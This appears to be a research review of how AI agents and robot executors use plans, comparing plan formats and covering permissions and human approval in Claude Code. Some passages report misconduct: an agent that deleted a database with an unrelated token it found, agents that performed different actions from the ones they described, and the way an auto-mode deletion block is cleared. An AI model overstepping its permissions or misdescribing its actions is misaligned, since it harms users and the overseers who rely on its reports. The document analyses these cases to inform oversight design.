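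The comparison with language used Language Table, a simulation in which a robot pushes blocks on a table. The alternatives sent the executor a written command from LLaVA or GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. LCB did better than both on tasks that required sorting several blocks or working out which block the user meant. A LLaVA model trained to write exactly the commands the executor knew came much closer to LCB. On the reasoning tasks, it did about as well as an executor given the correct command, and LCB did as well or slightly better.

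On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the robot had to carry out five reworded instructions in a row in an unfamiliar setting. LCB completed the first task in 73.6% of sequences and all five in 9.9%, compared with 65.2% and 6.1% for the same kind of executor without LLaVA. That executor already converted the words into a CLIP vector, so the comparison mostly measures the value of a better language model. On Language Table's original tasks, average success rose from 77% to 80%, and the paper suggests that the language model's extra capacity could account for part of this gain. LCB also trained the planner and executor together, while the written-command alternatives left the executor unchanged. The experiments support LCB as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing words with a vector.

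The executor receives only the vector, not the planner's sentence about the blue cube, so the sentence a person reads may not match what the vector makes the arm do.

### One executor, steered by vectors and by words

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Reasoning as a Distribution* by sending both kinds of command to the same executor, using a method called the Generative Plan Latent (GPL). Their executor is based on π₀, a vision-language-action model (one that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements).

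In the main test task, the instruction doesn't specify which of two identical cubes to pick up, an open choice like the four in the web shop. A planner trained to output a single best guess can fail badly here, because the guess that minimises the average squared error is the average of the valid plans, a point between the cubes. GPL's planner instead learns a distribution over plans and draws one, so the resulting vector specifies one cube. A small network converts the vector into eight token-like inputs, which the executor reads alongside the image and the instruction.

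The researchers trained a classifier to recognise which cube a plan vector refers to, and used it to steer the planner towards the requested cube. This raised the share of runs that followed the request from 48% to 94%. Steering the executor's movements in the same way, without a plan, produced no reliable gain.

For the comparison with language, Cercola and colleagues trained one executor with several input channels and switched on one channel at a time. The steer range measures how much the command changes which cube the arm goes for, with 0 meaning no effect. The table gives averages over three training runs.

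| Command channel | Steer range | Runs with a successful grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Plan vector | 0.54 | 33% |
| Choice made by a separate model that reasons in words | 0.02 | 50% |
| Instruction as text in the executor's own input | 0.18 | 13% |
| Instruction converted into eight token-like inputs | −0.03 | 6% |

The paper mainly compares the vector with the separate model. The executor was better at grasping cubes when the command came in words, but it mostly ignored which cube the command named. When the words and the vector conflicted, the vector determined the target in all 240 runs.

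This is good evidence that an executor can be competent and still ignore a command, but weaker evidence that words are a poor way to command robots. With the other two language channels, the arm grasped so rarely that their steer ranges are hard to interpret. The plan vector in this task is also a cube's position in three coordinates that the researchers chose, which is exactly what the executor needs to reach the right place. All the experiments ran in simulation, on tasks that the researchers mostly built themselves to contain an open choice.

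Cercola and colleagues also tested vectors with learned coordinates. A network compressed the arm's future path from 48 numbers to two, without any labels for the cubes. Steering with these two numbers raised the share of runs that followed the request from 50% to 78%. When the executor received the two numbers for the correct path directly, the share was 92%. So most of the failures came from the planner picking the wrong vector, but the executor also went to the wrong cube or missed in 8% of runs with the right vector.

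Changing which plans the planner favours doesn't require retraining it. The researchers sampled many candidate plans, scored them by how well similar plans had worked before, and favoured those with high scores. In one test, wide cans tipped over when the arm tried to grasp them, so the method shifted to pushing them. Whoever defines the score therefore makes a choice that the instruction left open.

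### When a vector makes a difference

The executor's indifference to some commands has a simple explanation. If it can work out what to do from the camera image, it has no reason to learn what the plan means. Cercola and colleagues call this the redundancy principle and measure redundancy as

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m,

where m is the number of possible decisions, y is the decision in the training demonstrations, c is what the executor can observe, and H(y | c) is the uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows c. R is near 0 if the scene gives no hint of the decision and near 1 if it gives the decision away. With two options, an R of 0.47 corresponds to being able to guess the decision from the scene with about 88% confidence.

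The test used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and required a robot to pick one of two bowls. With demonstrations that came from the model's own habits, R was 0.47. Pairing each scene with demonstrations of both choices lowered R to 0, with no other change to the training.

| Demonstrations | R | Followed the command for bowl 1 | Followed the command for bowl 2 | Steer range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
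| Habitual | 0.47 | 90% | 29% | 0.19 |
| Paired | 0 | 97% | 67% | 0.65 |

The percentages cover runs in which the arm grasped a bowl. The first executor picked bowl 1 in 90% of runs when the command was for bowl 1, but also in 71% of runs when the command was for bowl 2. Most of its apparent obedience was therefore habit, which a test using only commands for bowl 1 would have missed. Devstral-small's compliance with the standard plan for fixing bugs came from a similar habit.

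Redundancy does not fully explain the results. Even after the researchers removed it, adding the plan channel lowered the arm's grasp rate by about 27 percentage points. They had also preregistered four predictions about the size of the effects, and none came true.

Keeping an earlier plan can help when the executor loses sight of its target. In another experiment, the target disappeared from the camera image partway through the task. An executor that kept its earlier plan scored up to 36 points higher than the unmodified model, and also did better than one that made a new plan from each degraded image.

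### Measuring whether a robot uses its plan

The redundancy problem also affects plans that a person can read. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, built a planner that outputs waypoints instead of embeddings. Each waypoint gives the arm's target position, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and how many steps the movement should take. The executor is a separate network that refines random noise into a movement, using the images and the instruction as well as the waypoint.

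The researchers used two measurements. Sensitivity, S, compares how much the movement changes when they alter the waypoint with how much it changes anyway when the executor starts from different noise:

S(δ) = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖.

Here π is the executor's movement, q is the planned endpoint, δ is a change to that endpoint, and ε and ε′ are two noise samples. The images, the instruction and the arm's starting position stay the same. An S of 100% would mean that changing the plan affects the movement as much as drawing new noise does.

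Utility, U, is the success rate with the original plan minus the success rate after erasing the endpoint:

U = SR(P) − SR(P̃).

The researchers erased an endpoint by replacing it with the arm's current position, which made the altered plan an instruction to stay in place.

| Executor | S for the endpoint | Success with the plan intact | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint as extra input tokens | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
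| Waypoint sent to every layer, without limits | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Redesigned executor | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

These results come from LIBERO-Long, the part of LIBERO with the longest tasks, with 500 runs per condition. In the first design, erasing the planner's endpoint changed the arm's movement only 0.6% as much as new noise did, and the arm completed just as many tasks without it. Other inputs to the executor had much larger effects by the same measure: 281% for swapping the main camera image, 158% for swapping the instruction, and 19% for adding four steps to the planned duration.

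Sending the endpoint to every layer of the executor caused the opposite failure. In the training data, the distance from the current position to the endpoint is roughly the sum of the movements the executor has to produce. The executor could therefore reach a low training error by dividing that distance into steps, without using the images. It depended heavily on the plan and failed 85% of the tasks, always by running out of time. U was also largest for this executor, so neither a high S nor a high U means that an executor is good.

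The redesign, called normalized goal modulation, keeps the direct route but lets the endpoint influence only the early, coarse stage of refining a movement. During training, the researchers added noise to the endpoint and sometimes removed it, so the executor had to check it against the images. The redesigned executor kept 82% of the original response to a changed camera image.

Even this executor does not follow the plan closely. When every endpoint specified no movement, it still completed 88.8% of the tasks (96.2 minus 7.4), while an executor that took the endpoints literally would have completed almost none. It still had the plan's gripper commands and durations, and it had access to the scene and the instruction. This independence helps when the planner makes mistakes, but it also means the endpoints determined success in relatively few runs.

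Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much results vary between training runs. They also tested the method on a real two-armed robot, where the redesigned version succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 and 48 for the versions without the redesign. These differences are too small to show whether the improvement carries over to the real robot. They built the first design for the experiment, so its near-zero S doesn't show how common the problem is in other robots.

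### Why the open choices can't be listed

Counting discretion in the deployment example required listing C(π, s), the courses of action that satisfy the plan. That takes a way to check each course against the plan without running the executor. A person can check whether deleting p3 satisfies "remove the old previews", and a program can check whether the deletion satisfies a condition in code.

Suppose the web shop's planner sent the executor a vector instead, and the executor deleted p1 to p5. The vector has no words for the team to interpret, and nothing outside the two networks determines whether the plan included p3. If the vector is defined only by what the executor does with it, anything the executor does complies with the plan. The team then can't tell whether the plan left a choice open or the executor departed from it, and the two cases need different fixes.

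Running the executor many times with the same vector would show how its behaviour varies. For example, it might delete p3 in 30 of 100 runs. Like the entropy in the first section, this frequency measures the executor's tendencies and does not show which behaviour the planner intended.

Researchers can change the vector, keep everything else the same and observe the effect. Vezhnevets and colleagues fed their Worker a random goal, held it constant and recorded where the player's submarine went in the game Seaquest. Different goals kept it in different parts of the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, they looked for the later state that best matched each goal, and the most frequent matches were useful landmarks in the first room.

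Such tests cover only the vectors and situations that researchers try. For GPL's two-number plans, trying 20 values of each number takes 400 runs per scene. FeUdal Networks compress a goal into 16 numbers, so the same grid would have 20¹⁶ points, or about 6.6 × 10²⁰. Researchers can sample these points, but they may miss a region where the executor does something dangerous. They would also have to repeat the tests after retraining either network.

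A vector is easier to check if something other than the executor defines its meaning. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, which turns an instruction into a series of subgoals, which are vectors that represent future camera images. An existing image model, used without retraining, defines this representation. An optimiser takes the place of a trained executor. It tries many action sequences in a learned simulation and picks one whose predicted images come close to the subgoals. The system predicts new subgoals at every planning step.

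LAGO's subgoals and real images share one representation, so software can measure how far the actual scene is from a subgoal, and a person can look up the recorded image that best matches the subgoal. The distance works something like a test of whether the plan succeeded, but somebody has to decide how small it must be to count as success. By design, the optimiser is rewarded for passing near each subgoal and may take any path between them.

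### What vectors convey better than words

Some movements are hard to specify in words. *From LLMs to Actions* gives the example of writing step-by-step instructions for a robot to dance to a song. *RoboInter1.5* (2026), which presents a collection of annotated robot recordings, similarly argues that language alone is too sparse to convey detailed, rapidly changing physical information. For example, "Grip the mug firmly but not too tightly" doesn't specify the position, angle or force, and an executor that guesses any of them wrong may drop the mug.

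A vector can also be much faster to produce. A language model writes a plan one token at a time, and Xie and colleagues' first planner took 1.1 seconds to plan about half a second of movement, so the arms stood still 71% of the time. Producing one whole waypoint per step cut planning to 0.125 seconds. In GPL, sampling one plan vector took about 80 times less computation than writing out one chain of reasoning. Vectors also let researchers train the planner and executor together, as in LCB, so they can use errors in the arm's movement to correct the planner.

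None of this would help the web shop much, because its choices, such as whether to archive or delete and whose previews to touch, are among a few options that already have names. A word or a line of code can specify each choice exactly, and a person can check it before anything happens.

For robots, explicit numbers offer a compromise, because they carry more physical detail than a sentence and people can still review them. The recordings in *RoboInter1.5*, for example, include the objects' outlines, the points where the gripper makes contact and the path of the arm, all of which a person can view on top of the image. But a plan that people can read doesn't necessarily affect what the robot does. In Xie and colleagues' first design, someone reviewing the waypoints could have replaced a dangerous endpoint with a safe one, and the arm would have moved almost exactly as before.

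## What happens to task success when only the format changes

Xie and colleagues' first robot executor finished as many tasks after they erased the planner's endpoints as before, so a plan's content can matter less than one would expect. Several groups have run a related test on agents with text plans. They keep the tasks and models the same, change the plan's format and compare success rates. Changing only the format is hard, because a planner that has to write pseudocode instead of a paragraph also tends to give different instructions.

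### Four formats on the same web tasks

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* compares four plan formats on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. PlanAhead's planner writes a numbered list of subgoals, an unordered checklist of conditions to meet, a narrative paragraph, or pseudocode that no interpreter runs. The plan is advisory in every format. GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each served as planner and as executor, which made nine pairings. Each pairing tried every task five times with each format.

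The formats leave different choices to the executor. Unlike a numbered list, the checklist lets it choose the order of the steps. The researchers also asked the planner to allow for obstacles and different page layouts when it wrote pseudocode, but not when it wrote a list or a checklist.

Because agents often solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, the researchers split the success rate into two parts. Let T be the number of tasks, R the number of runs per task, A the set of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and w the total number of successful runs. The achievement rate, solved-task consistency and success rate are

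AR = |A| / T,

STC = w / (|A| · R),

SR = AR · STC = w / (T · R).

In the paper's example, an agent tries three tasks five times each and solves one, in two of its five runs. Its achievement rate is 1/3, its consistency is 2/5 and its success rate is 2/15, or about 13%. Splitting the success rate into achievement rate and consistency distinguishes an agent that solves one task every time from an agent that solves five tasks once each, although both have the same success rate.

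The table shows the achievement rate on 158 hard tasks, meaning tasks that an agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models.

| Planner | Executor | List | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.4% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.0% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
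| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | 2.5% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL | 3.2% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% |

Achievement ranged from 2.5% to 10.7%, and consistency from 30% to 85%. The best achievement, 10.7% with a list, is about 17 tasks, and the same two models solved about 15 (9.5%) with a narrative. The widest gap between formats in any row, 4.5 points, is only about seven tasks.

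The 95% confidence intervals for the two best results overlap, at 7.0–10.8% for the list and 5.7–9.5% for the narrative. The upper end of each interval equals the observed rate, which would happen if the researchers had resampled the five runs of each task. Intervals calculated that way reflect random variation between runs of the same task, but not how the results would change with a different set of tasks. Some percentages in the table are possible with 167 tasks but not with 158, so the rows may not all cover the same tasks.

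Averaged over the nine rows, task success ranges from 5.1% with pseudocode to 6.3% with narrative. Averaged over formats and planners, it ranges from 4.5% with Qwen as the executor to 7.9% with Gemini. The choice of executor therefore made more difference than the choice of format.

The paper concludes that different models benefit from different formats. With Qwen as executor, the checklist had the highest achievement rate whichever model wrote the plan. This is weak evidence, because even if format made no difference, there would be about an 18% chance that one format came first with all three plan-writing models for at least one of the three executors. The checklist also had a slightly lower success rate than the narrative when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the plans for Qwen (2.2% against 2.3%).

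The evidence that narrative plans help is better for GPT-4.1-mini as executor. When it wrote the plans itself, it succeeded in 3.8% of runs with a narrative and 2.1% with a list. When Qwen wrote them, the rates were 4.0% and 1.7%. But when Gemini wrote them, the rates were 3.0% and 3.1%, so any advantage of the narrative seems to depend on the planner as well as the executor.

### Planning or extra attempts

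Planned agents solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once, and the paper attributes all of these successes to planning. It reports no further runs of the unplanned agent on the hard tasks, so there is no direct comparison. The number of hard tasks fell from 188 after one run of each model to 158 after five, and the researchers acknowledge that more runs would probably have reduced it further. The planned agents also had many more attempts, up to 195 per task across the nine pairings, four formats and a separate replanning agent.

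If an agent without a plan has a 2% chance of solving a certain task in any attempt, it has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of failing 25 times in a row, in which case the task will count as hard. In five more attempts without a plan, it has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of solving the task at least once. The agent could therefore reach an achievement rate of about 10% on a set of such tasks without any planning.

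Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because the consistency figures are too high. If the agent had only a 2% chance per attempt, it would usually solve an "achieved" task in one of five runs, which gives a consistency of about 21%. The lowest consistency in the study was 30%, and most were much higher. The planned agents could therefore do some of these tasks fairly reliably. Planning is the most likely reason, although the two setups also differed in other ways. For example, the executor's choices had no randomness, while the unplanned agent's had some.

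The replanning agent used one model to write a new list of steps before every action. Its achievement rate was 5.1% with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen and 9.5% with Gemini, and it matched or beat all four fixed formats with every model. It was less consistent than the best fixed format because it sometimes lost track of what it had already done. For example, when asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, it entered the right price but didn't save it, then reduced the price again, and continued until it ran out of steps.

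### PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal language that researchers in automated planning developed in 1998. Each type of action has parameters, preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. For the web shop, an archive action might look like this:

```
(:action archive
  :parameters (?d - deployment)
  :precondition (and (preview ?d) (owned-by-team ?d))
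  :effect (archived ?d))
```

A classical planner uses the preconditions and effects defined in PDDL to search for a valid sequence of actions. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a language model instead wrote the steps first, such as `(search "red t-shirt")` and `(filter_by_price "low")`, and then wrote preconditions and effects to fit them. Another model call, not a solver, turned each step into clicks and typing. PDDL gave the plan a fixed format but not the guarantee it has in classical planning.

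The study compared PDDL plans and prose plans with human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The table shows the results for GPT-5 nano.

| Measure | Human plan | Prose plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Average number of clicks, searches and other actions | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Human steps with an exact counterpart | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Planner's steps that match no human step | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

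Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also agreed more closely with the human plans when they wrote PDDL, though Gemini's gain was small (64.3% against 61.4%). When executed, GPT-5 nano's PDDL plans did only slightly worse than the human plans, while the prose plans did worse than both.

Some of this difference may not come from the notation. The prompt for prose plans asked the model to consider whether each subgoal could be broken into clicks and typing, and one of the resulting plans began with "CLICK on the Men category". A model also judged whether the executor had completed each step. It could check a PDDL step against its written effects, but for a prose step it had only the sentence. The researchers compared 50 of the judge's verdicts with their own and agreed with 82%.

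Formal notation can also hide a vague step. One task involved cars built between 1992 and 2015, and the filter step in both the prose plan and the PDDL plan covered only years before 2015. Another task was to find the highest-rated activity. The prose step was to find the card with the highest rating, while the PDDL step was `(select_top_result)`, which gives the same result only if the site lists activities by rating or an earlier step has sorted them.

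GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks even with the human plans. Aghzal and colleagues therefore identify execution as the main bottleneck, and a better format can't prevent failures that happen even when the plan is good. In one case, the step `(select_park "Great Escape Park")` was clear, but the executor couldn't operate the drop-down menu and kept trying the same selection.

Agreement with a human plan is also a poor guide to task success. After one round of replanning, GPT-5 nano completed more tasks, but the share of human steps that its plans matched exactly fell from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL and from 60.6% to 56.1% for prose. Part of this drop may be because the model was instructed to write only the remaining steps if it kept the original plan.

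### Pseudocode and programs that nobody runs

In *PGPO*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write a plan and then carry it out, so the same model was planner and executor. They had GPT-4o summarise the reasoning in each recording of a successful run, both as a prose plan and as pseudocode. They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the recordings with prose plans, pseudocode or no plan.

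The tests were online shopping and ALFWorld's household chores, the latter in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms. Pseudocode did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Prose did better in the other two, both in familiar rooms. The researchers suggest that pseudocode encourages a model to learn general steps it can reuse in new rooms.

The differences were again small in a check where Mistral-7B wrote the training plans itself. After training, it solved 97 of 134 chores in unfamiliar rooms with pseudocode (72.4%), 93 with prose (69.4%) and 92 with no plan (68.7%). For Llama-2-7B, a longer training method widened the gap between pseudocode and prose to seven tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but the gap in familiar rooms was one task out of 140.

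Cao and colleagues also tried plans in Python, which did worse than pseudocode in all eight comparisons on ALFWorld and worse than no plan in five. They blame the difficulty of writing code and the length of the plans, one of which listed nearly every place in a kitchen where an apple might be. The model wrote each program as text and then chose its own actions, with no interpreter running the code, so the format had none of the reliability of the web shop's loop. The result is therefore weak evidence about programs that a runtime executes.

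### How much detail to give

Plans in the same format can differ in how finely they divide the task. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to choose the level of detail for each task. The first level is a short, complete plan, and the second and third each cover the same task in more steps than the level before. The planner can stop after any level, and the executor reads every level the planner wrote.

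To find out how much detail each training task needed, the researchers had GPT-4o write five plans with three levels each. An executor, Llama-3.1-8B, tried the task several times with only the first level of a plan, then with the first two, then with all three. The researchers kept the version with the highest average reward, or the one with fewer levels if there was a tie. The planner learned from these selections.

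The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the executor. ALFWorld figures are percentages of tasks solved. Figures for ScienceWorld, the simulation of simple experiments, are average rewards out of 100. MPO is an earlier method whose planner writes a single level for every task.

| Plan | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
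| No plan | 25.0 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| MPO | 50.0 | 52.2 | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| Always one level | 25.7 | 23.9 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| Always two levels | 52.9 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| Always three levels | 50.0 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| Level chosen for each task | 54.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.3 |

Choosing the number of levels for each task worked best on ALFWorld, but always using three did better on ScienceWorld. Tan and colleagues capped plans at three levels and acknowledge that more might help. The number of levels can't explain all the differences in task success. On ALFWorld, MPO's executor solved about twice as many tasks as the executor paired with the planner restricted to one level, even though both followed single-level plans.

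Training the planner on an executor's results mattered more than using a strong model to write the plan. When GPT-4o wrote plans from examples, without such training, five executors did worse than with no plan in eight of ten comparisons on ALFWorld. In unfamiliar rooms, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 75.4% with no plan to 54.5% with GPT-4o's plans, but rose to 88.8% with plans from the trained planner, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. The paper also recommends training the planner with the executor that will later use the plans, but Qwen2.5-7B did better with a planner trained this way only on ScienceWorld, and did worse on ALFWorld.

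More detail can also restrict an executor too much. On the easy WebArena tasks, executors sometimes failed because the plan specified an exact word or section of a page to search for. They could have found another route if the plan had described only the goal.

A detailed plan can still leave the important choices open. The third-level instructions let GPT-4o use action formats such as "take the object from the container" without referring to specific objects. A third-level plan for the web shop could therefore have ten steps, from opening the list to sending the message, and still refer to "the old previews" throughout. In UnderSpecBench, a vague target did more damage than a vague action, so ten steps written this way would protect p4 and p5 less than one sentence that names p1 and p2.

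### Fewer choices or a clearer reminder

A structured plan could improve results because it leaves the executor less to decide, or because its format makes the same instructions easier to use. Many of these experiments changed both at once. Cao and colleagues give the example of heating an apple in a kitchen with a microwave, a toaster and four stove burners. The prose plan specified "a microwave or other suitable appliance", while the pseudocode specified the microwave and listed the fridge and cabinets as places to look for the apple. If the toaster and each burner count as suitable, the prose left six options, or about 2.6 bits, and the pseudocode left one. Adding the same details to the prose plan might have helped just as much.

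Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions more nearly constant in *Plan-and-Patch*. They trained two planners, an ordinary language model and a diffusion model (which fills in many words at a time), to write the same actions and arguments in two formats. One format used tags to mark the start and end of every subgoal, action, argument and expected result. The other used phase headings and numbered steps in prose. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two executors completed with identical stored plans.

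| Tasks | Planner | Qwen3-8B, tags | Qwen3-8B, prose | Claude Sonnet 5, tags | Claude Sonnet 5, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Diffusion | 44.0 | 61.9 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| ALFWorld | Ordinary | 45.5 | 67.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | Diffusion | 63.0 | 69.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | Ordinary | 66.0 | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as executor, prose plans beat tagged plans by 6 to 22 points, although both formats specified actions in the same way. This suggests that presentation alone can make a large difference to a small executor. However, the researchers had to retrain each planner for each format, so the plans may also have differed in quality, and they trained each version only once.

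Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that presentation matters. They compared executors that read every level of a plan with executors that read only the most detailed one. The coarse levels describe the same approach in fewer steps, so they should add few new instructions. Including them still raised results by four to five points in three of four comparisons and lowered them by about one point in the fourth. On ALFWorld in unfamiliar rooms, for example, results rose from 54.5% to 59.0%. A short overview may help the executor keep track of the goal. Similarly, reminders of the plan helped software agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments, though most of the agents did not follow the plan more closely.

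The direction of the effect differs between studies. Pseudocode and PDDL did better than prose, while tagged plans and unexecuted Python did worse than prose or pseudocode. Length may explain part of this, since the PDDL plans were shorter than the prose ones and the Python plans were longer than the pseudocode. Length can't explain all of it, because Tan and colleagues' executors did better with the longer plans that included every level.

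### Whether the results apply to stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. The models in the WebArena study date from 2025, and two of the four that Cao and colleagues tested belong to the Llama 2 family from 2023. Kumar and colleagues, however, used Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger executor than the others. With it, the gap between formats shrank from 6–22 points to 0–2.

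Changing the executor had a larger effect than changing the format. With the same plans, replacing Qwen3-8B with Sonnet 5 raised success by 18 to 52 points. The tagged ALFWorld plans that Qwen3-8B completed less than half the time were therefore good enough for a stronger model. The researchers could identify the step at which Qwen3-8B failed in 106 of its ALFWorld failures. In 103 of these, that step matched the corresponding step in a successful reference plan, although an earlier step may sometimes have caused the failure.

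Sonnet 5 completed about 95% of the tasks with either format, which leaves at most six points for improvement. This result therefore doesn't show that format is irrelevant for strong models. A test on tasks that Sonnet 5 completes half the time would be more informative. The high success rate also doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 carried out the plans more reliably or worked around their mistakes. If it worked around them, the planner had less control over the result than the success rate suggests.

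### Why success is not a measure of discretion

Suppose a benchmark includes the web shop's clean-up and counts a run as successful if p1 and p2 are no longer running at the end. One agent gets the sentence "Remove the old preview deployments and tell their owners", and another runs the four-line loop. The sentence allows sixteen courses of action, and all of them remove p1 and p2 if the team says yes whenever the executor asks. Both agents would then score 100%, even though the sentence leaves 4 bits of discretion and the loop leaves none. Some of the courses that pass permanently delete another team's preview.

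A stricter test could compare the whole final state with the one result the team wanted. An executor that habitually archived only the team's unused previews would still score 100% on this test when given the vague sentence. A loop with the wrong definition of "old" would score zero, although it leaves the executor no choice. Task success therefore shows whether somebody made the right choices, but not whether the executor was free to make them.

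The WebArena study let the planner's output vary but removed randomness from the executor's, so most of the variation between runs probably came from different plans. Consistency is therefore probably not a better measure here, although an executor with many open choices could behave differently from run to run.

To measure how much choice a plan leaves the executor, researchers would need to give several executors the same plan and starting state, run each many times, and record every final state, not only whether the run succeeded. Even then, they would see only what those executors tend to do, not everything the plan allows. Kumar and colleagues gave the same stored plans to two executors but compared only success.

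## Permissions, approval and the right to change the plan

The prose plan for the web shop's clean-up allows sixteen courses of action, none of which affects the live shop. But if the executor's credentials can delete any of the ten deployments, it can delete any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of them, and 768 of those sets include at least one production deployment. Rewriting an advisory plan as a checklist or pseudocode removes none of those sets. The executor's limits come from its permissions, whoever approves its actions, and whoever may change the plan after work has begun.

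### Permissions and tools

With a general shell tool, the executor can run any command the machine accepts, so it can use any credential it finds there. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token from a file unrelated to its task. A tool that only archives a named preview can keep the credential inside its own software, where the executor can't reach it.

| What the executor can use | Possible end states | Worst outcome |
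|---|---|---|
| Credentials that delete any deployment | 1,024 | The live shop and every preview are gone |
| A tool that archives a named preview | 256 | The archive holds all eight previews, including another team's |
| A tool that archives only the team's own previews | 128 | The archive holds all seven, including five still in use |

The last tool could also refuse to delete any preview used in the past thirty days. Only p1 and p2 would then be at risk, so an executor that ignored its plan could do little harm. But the tool would then contain most of the plan. If a client cancelled a project and the team wanted p6 deleted the same day, the tool would refuse. A shell can handle such cases, and in *Is Bash All You Need?*, agents with only a shell did better than agents with narrower tools.

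Users also widen permissions for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. A rule that allows any Python program is hardly narrower than one that allows any command, because a Python program can start any command.

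A rule that forbids an action is more dependable than a request in conversation. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, deny rules hold in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all checks. If the user only writes "don't push", the software that reviews Claude's actions looks for that message each time, and can lose it when the system summarises a long conversation.

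### What a reviewer can check

A person who approves the clean-up before it starts can check different things in each format.

| Format | What the reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The aim, and whether the plan mentions other teams | Which previews the executor will count as old |
| Graph of tool calls | Which tools run and in what order, such as a deletion that nobody confirms | The IDs that will replace a placeholder |
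| Script | The exact conditions, including the owner and the thirty days | Errors in the data, and the answers of any model the script calls |
| Vector | Nothing, unless someone decodes it or tests the executor | What the executor will do |

Claude Code guards against one version of the placeholder problem in auto mode, where software reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks a forced deletion if the command gives its target as a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. Claude can clear the block by rerunning the command with the actual path written out. The web shop's team could likewise refuse to approve "archive the old ones from step 1" and wait until the listing step has run to approve "archive p1 and p2".

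The approval screen also affects what people check. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code asks for approval of a dynamic workflow in the terminal, it lists the planned phases and offers to run the workflow, show the script or cancel. For a saved workflow, the user can also choose not to be asked again. The phases are titles that Claude writes along with the script. A phase titled "Archive unused previews" would look the same whether or not the script checked who owned the previews, so the code's precision helps only reviewers who open the script.

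An agent's description of its actions can also be wrong. In the exploratory part of *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often agents should ask for confirmation, the agents' most frequent error was carrying out a different action from the one they described. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using an agent as a daily assistant, suggests that participants may have overlooked wrong steps in prose plans because the plans sounded plausible, but it did not measure this.

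Showing the structure of an agent's work helps with some mistakes. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's finished work as a chat with people who reviewed it as a workflow. The workflow group recalled more of the agent's major steps. The workflow helped more clearly when an error was visible in its structure than when the agent had mistaken a fictional place on a CV for a real European location. These people were reviewing completed work, but a graph shown in advance probably has the same limit. It would show the web shop's team that nobody confirms the deletion, but not that a model had misread a date.

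Approving a plan can also change the executor's permissions. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude can explore a project and propose changes but normally can't edit the source. When it presents a plan, the user can accept it and switch to auto mode, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or keep planning. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, accepting the plan can turn off nearly all of those checks, including for subagents. The new mode determines which later actions need approval, whether or not they appear in the plan.

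### Approval fatigue

Ji and colleagues, like many others, mention that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 Anthropic put it at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

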